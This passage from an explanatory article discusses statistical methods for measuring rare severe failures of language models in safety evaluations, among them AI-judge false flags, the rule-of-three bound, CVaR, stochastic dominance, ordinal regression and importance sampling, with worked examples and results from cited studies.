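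MagicSchool reduced false flags by rewriting its grading instructions, choosing a judge model for each type of failure and, for most types, running the judge several times. A response failed only if the judge failed it in every run. On the synthetic test cases, the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. The system also caught all 570 severe failures in a separate test set, but Rohlfs and colleagues had designed those failures to be unmistakable. Requiring unanimity could miss subtler failures, as it can with NOHARM's physicians.

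### Blinding and reanalysis

Blinded graders don't know which model wrote a response. For a human grader, it may be enough to remove the names and mix the responses from both models. An AI judge might still respond to a familiar style, so it makes sense to add a second judge from another developer. In NOHARM, OpenAI's models still got the highest ratings from Claude and Gemini graders. This is reassuring about favouritism, but the judges could still share mistakes. The three AI judges in the 2025 ranking study came from different developers but agreed with each other more than with people.

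Evaluators can also merge adjacent severity levels and repeat the analysis. If the result changes when serious and catastrophic failures share a level, it depends on a boundary that graders may not draw reliably. When single responses are compared and failures are rare, merging harmful levels has almost no effect on the win ratio, so this check is more informative for batches. The check also can't detect harmless responses wrongly graded catastrophic, because merging the levels still counts them as harmful. These could easily be the most common false flags, since most responses are harmless.

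A better test for false flags is to change grades at random, as *XL-SafetyBench* does, but with a different error rate for each model. The evaluator can increase the gap between the two rates until the winner changes, then judge whether a gap that large is plausible. When catastrophic flags alone decide the comparison between A and B, the winner changes at a gap of 0.18 percentage points.

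## Methods that measure rare severe failures directly

Even with perfect grading, an evaluation that finds no catastrophic failures shows only that they aren't common. If a model's true catastrophic-failure rate is *p*, it gives *n* clean responses in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean responses, the true rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 catastrophic failures per million responses.

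Model B in the worked example had no catastrophes in 1,000 responses, but its true rate could still be higher than the 0.2% observed for Model A. Lowering the upper bound on its rate to one in a million would take about 3 million responses without a catastrophe. These figures hold only if the responses are independent. If the 1,000 responses come from a few templates and are equivalent to only 345 independent ones, as in the earlier example, the upper bound rises to roughly 0.9%.

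### What a clean benchmark can certify

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result, meaning no failures, should change someone's mind. The method compares the possibility that the model's harm rate is *p* with the possibility that it is half of *p*. With 520 prompts, a model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of a clean result, and one that fails 0.05% of the time has a 77% chance. After a clean result, someone who had thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher rate only slightly, from 50% to 44%.

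The table shows how many clean, independent responses it takes to do better.

| What the clean result should do | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at rate *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

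The hundredfold standard would suit a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts, a test with no failures can't halve the odds for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough that a model with a harm rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of showing no failures, but none is large enough for a rate of 0.1%. A model with that lower rate would complete AdvBench's 520 prompts without a failure 59% of the time, and the largest suite 12% of the time. Comparing two models is harder, and the suites' chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%.

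The conclusion that these suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare catastrophes seems right. But Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates, so the audit is less empirical than it sounds. Two of the suites don't measure harmful responses. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Comparing *p* with half of *p* is also a demanding test. When *p* is 0.1%, it takes 1,386 clean responses to halve the odds of the higher rate, whereas 693 would be enough if the alternative were a model that never fails.

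A single failure can be evidence that a model is safer. On 520 prompts, a model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures, and one that fails 0.5% of the time should produce two or three, so seeing only one favours the lower rate by about 7 to 1. When the higher rate is below about 0.27%, and the lower rate is still half of it, a single failure favours the higher rate instead. Below 0.13%, a single failure is also stronger evidence than a clean result. Catastrophes should be in that range, so one confirmed catastrophe is stronger evidence than 520 clean responses.

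Developers often don't publish the counts needed for these calculations. In nine of their model reports, the newest from May 2025, Kaur found just one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact total. Even exact counts can leave the rate unclear. In its Claude 2 report, Anthropic says that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.3% and 3.1%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

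Skilled attackers could provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, as would about 4,400 prompts without a severe failure when *p* is 0.1%. To measure the real success rate against unsafe models, testers would have to run the campaign against a model they know to be unsafe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it uses hundreds of prompts, because the testers adapt each prompt to the previous response.

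### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average severity of the worst outcomes, often the worst 5%. Calculating it requires a numerical weight for each severity level.

Suppose a minor failure has a weight of 1 and a catastrophe 100. The worst 50 of Model A's 1,000 responses are its two catastrophes and 48 minor failures, so its CVaR is 248 / 50, or 4.96. Model B's worst 50 are all minor failures, so its CVaR is 1.

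When only the worst 5% of outcomes are averaged, B comes out ahead at any catastrophe weight above 1. Under weighted mean harm, the weight had to be above 15. The threshold is lower here because the worst 5% leaves out 30 of B's 80 minor failures. Averaging the worst 6% raises the break-even weight to 5, the worst 7% raises it to 10, and from 8% upwards it is 15 again. The cut-off therefore acts as a second, less visible set of weights.

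If both models do harm in less than 5% of responses, CVaR at the 5% cut-off ranks them the same way as the weighted mean. The worst 5% contains every harmful response plus some harmless ones, so CVaR is exactly 20 times the weighted mean. To concentrate on the tail, an evaluator would have to average something like the worst 0.1%, or one response in 1,000.

CVaR also depends on whether the sample happens to include any catastrophes. If A's true catastrophe rate is 0.2%, a new sample of 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of containing none. If that sample again had 50 minor failures, A's CVaR would fall to 1, the same as B's.

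Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each response for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and factual unreliability. A formula combined these into one risk score, which rises steeply when several of them are high. The CVaR is the average score on each model's worst 5% of prompts, about 45 in all. These are some of the results:

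| Model | Average risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

Abhishek and colleagues say that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their model-level results don't show this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have nearly the same average risk, and their CVaRs differ by 8%. Ranking by CVaR instead of average risk swaps those two models and leaves the other nine in the same order. Average risk rises almost 14-fold from the safest model to the least safe, while CVaR rises fivefold, so average risk separates the models more.

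So in these data, CVaR would rarely have changed the choice of model. It might matter more where severe failures are rarer, but then 901 prompts with one response each would be too few. Another concern is that two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Abhishek and colleagues report that the ranking by CVaR was stable when they removed judges.

### Comparing whole distributions

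Stochastic dominance removes the need to pick a single cut-off. First-order dominance is the stochastic order described earlier, in which one model is at least as safe as the other at every cut-off on the severity scale. The dominant model has a weighted mean harm no higher than the other's under any weights that rise with severity, so people who disagree about the weights can still agree on which model to prefer. But often neither model dominates, as with A and B.

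Second-order dominance can settle more comparisons, but it requires numerical weights. One model dominates another in this sense if its CVaR is at least as low as the other's at every cut-off, from the single worst response to the whole sample. B dominates A if a catastrophe is weighted at least 15 times as heavily as a minor failure. Below that weight, neither model dominates, because B does better in the extreme tail but A does better on average.

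*Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) was an early application of stochastic dominance to language models. It ranked 12 models on instruction following, using 5,000 test items and a score that combined eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 ranked near last by stochastic dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which many leaderboards used. Nitsure and colleagues explain that the win rate counts how often a model wins but ignores how bad its worst outputs are. The same objection applies to the win ratio for single responses, although the scores in this test measured answer quality, not harm. In a second test, on toxic text from five models, the first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed.

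Dominance is hard to establish from a sample, because the inequality has to hold everywhere in the distribution. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measured how badly each pair of models violated it. Their violation ratio is 0 if the first model dominates and 1 if the second does, and they ranked each model by its average ratio against all the others. This always gives a ranking, but the ranking again depends on how heavily each severity level is weighted. The first-order ratio squares the gaps between the two models' sorted scores, so B beats A once a catastrophe is weighted more than about 4.7 times as heavily as a minor failure. As with one-versus-rest win differences, a model's average also depends on which other models are in the comparison.

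### Modelling all the levels together

Ordinal regression usually means the proportional-odds model, which fits a single odds ratio for more severe harm across all cut-offs on the scale. Suppose 10% of one model's responses are minor or worse, 1% are serious or worse and 0.01% are catastrophic. For a second model with an odds ratio of 2 relative to the first, the regression implies shares of 18.2%, 1.98% and 0.02%.

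*Same Model, Different Weakness* fitted a regression of this kind to 52,272 human ratings on a five-level harm scale. Eighteen raters judged responses to 363 adversarial scenarios, with and without images, in English and Mexican Spanish. The regression also accounted for some scenarios being more harmful than others and some raters being stricter.

| Model | Odds ratio for more severe harm, against Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Ratings above "not at all harmful" |
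|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 11.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.30 | 14.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 6.68 | 33.4% |
| Pixtral Large | 9.61 | 41.2% |

The odds ratios put the models in the same order as the plain harm rate. They make the differences look larger, partly because they compare models on the same scenario with the same rater. Pixtral's odds ratio would be about 5.5 if calculated directly from the harm rates. A single figure per model also hides that Pixtral and Qwen Omni switch places in Spanish, where Qwen Omni had the higher harm rate. Because a quarter of all ratings were above the lowest level, the study provides little evidence about how the method handles rare failures.

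When catastrophes are rare, the estimated catastrophe rate depends mostly on the proportional-odds assumption. The assumption allows plentiful data on minor failures to improve the estimate, but the result can be badly wrong if the assumption fails, as it could when training reduces only rude replies. The regression fitted to Models A and B gives B an odds ratio of about 1.58 for more severe harm. This implies about 1.2 catastrophes per 1,000 responses for B and 0.8 for A, although A produced both of the observed catastrophes.

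A more flexible regression estimates a separate odds ratio at each cut-off. This would show the disagreement between A and B, but the estimate at the highest cut-off would again depend on two catastrophes.

### Sampling where the failures are

Importance sampling tries to produce catastrophes that the evaluator hasn't seen, which none of the previous methods can do. The evaluator samples responses from a less safe variant of the model that gives harmful responses more often. The evaluator then weights each harmful response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the variant.

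Suppose a model responds harmfully to a certain request once in 10,000 times. A sample of 500 responses has a 95% chance of containing no harmful ones. If a variant of the model responds harmfully 10% of the time, 500 of its responses would contain about 50 harmful ones. In the simplest case, each of these is 1,000 times less likely under the original model, so it counts as 0.001 of a harmful response. The estimated rate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

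In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on five fairly small open-weight models and 313 harmful requests. They first drew 10,000 ordinary responses to each request. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B gave only one response per request, always choosing the most likely next word, each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%, a difference that the single responses had not shown.

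Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to give similar estimates. Angell and colleagues say that 500 responses are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The evidence is weaker for probabilities that low, because 10,000 ordinary responses would contain only one harmful response on average. Their main comparison also leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful responses, which are the cases where evaluators most need the method.

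A request's estimated risk is a poor guide to the risk of other requests, even close paraphrases. Rewording one request raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. Angell and colleagues therefore also predicted the highest risk among new requests. If a share *F* of requests has a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. For example, if 99.9% of requests are below the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 1,000 is above it. The predictions were accurate for about 5,400 held-out requests. But these and the test data were paraphrases of the same 309 requests, split at random, so the highest risk among real users' requests would probably be harder to predict.

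The method still depends on an accurate grader. In the example with 500 responses, a harmless response that the grader wrongly flags would count as about 1.1 failures, because the original model is slightly more likely than the variant to give it. That error would add 0.22 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. The variant must also fail in the same ways as the original. If it almost never produces a kind of catastrophe that the original can produce, a modest sample will miss it and the estimate will probably be too low.

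### Weights, rankings and unseen catastrophes

| Method | Needs numerical severity weights? | Can it rank two models? | If neither model has an observed catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/*n* bound | No | No, models with equally long clean records get the same bound | Still gives an upper limit |
| CVaR | Yes | Yes | Ignores the catastrophic level |
| First-order dominance | No | Only if neither the harm rate nor any higher level favours the other model | Lower levels decide |
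| Second-order dominance | Yes | Only if the same model is ahead at every cut-off | Lower levels decide |
| Ordinal regression | No | Yes, if one odds ratio fits all levels | Cannot estimate the catastrophic-failure rate |
| Importance sampling | No | Yes, at one chosen severity level | Can still estimate the rate, if the variant produces catastrophes |

If two models each give 1,000 responses without a failure, importance sampling is the only method here that might show which is more prone to catastrophe. Angell and colleagues' version, however, requires access to the model's internal parameters. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a commercial model would need the developer to run the method or give them access. Angell and colleagues hope later versions will need only the ability to write the start of the model's response and see the probabilities of its next words.
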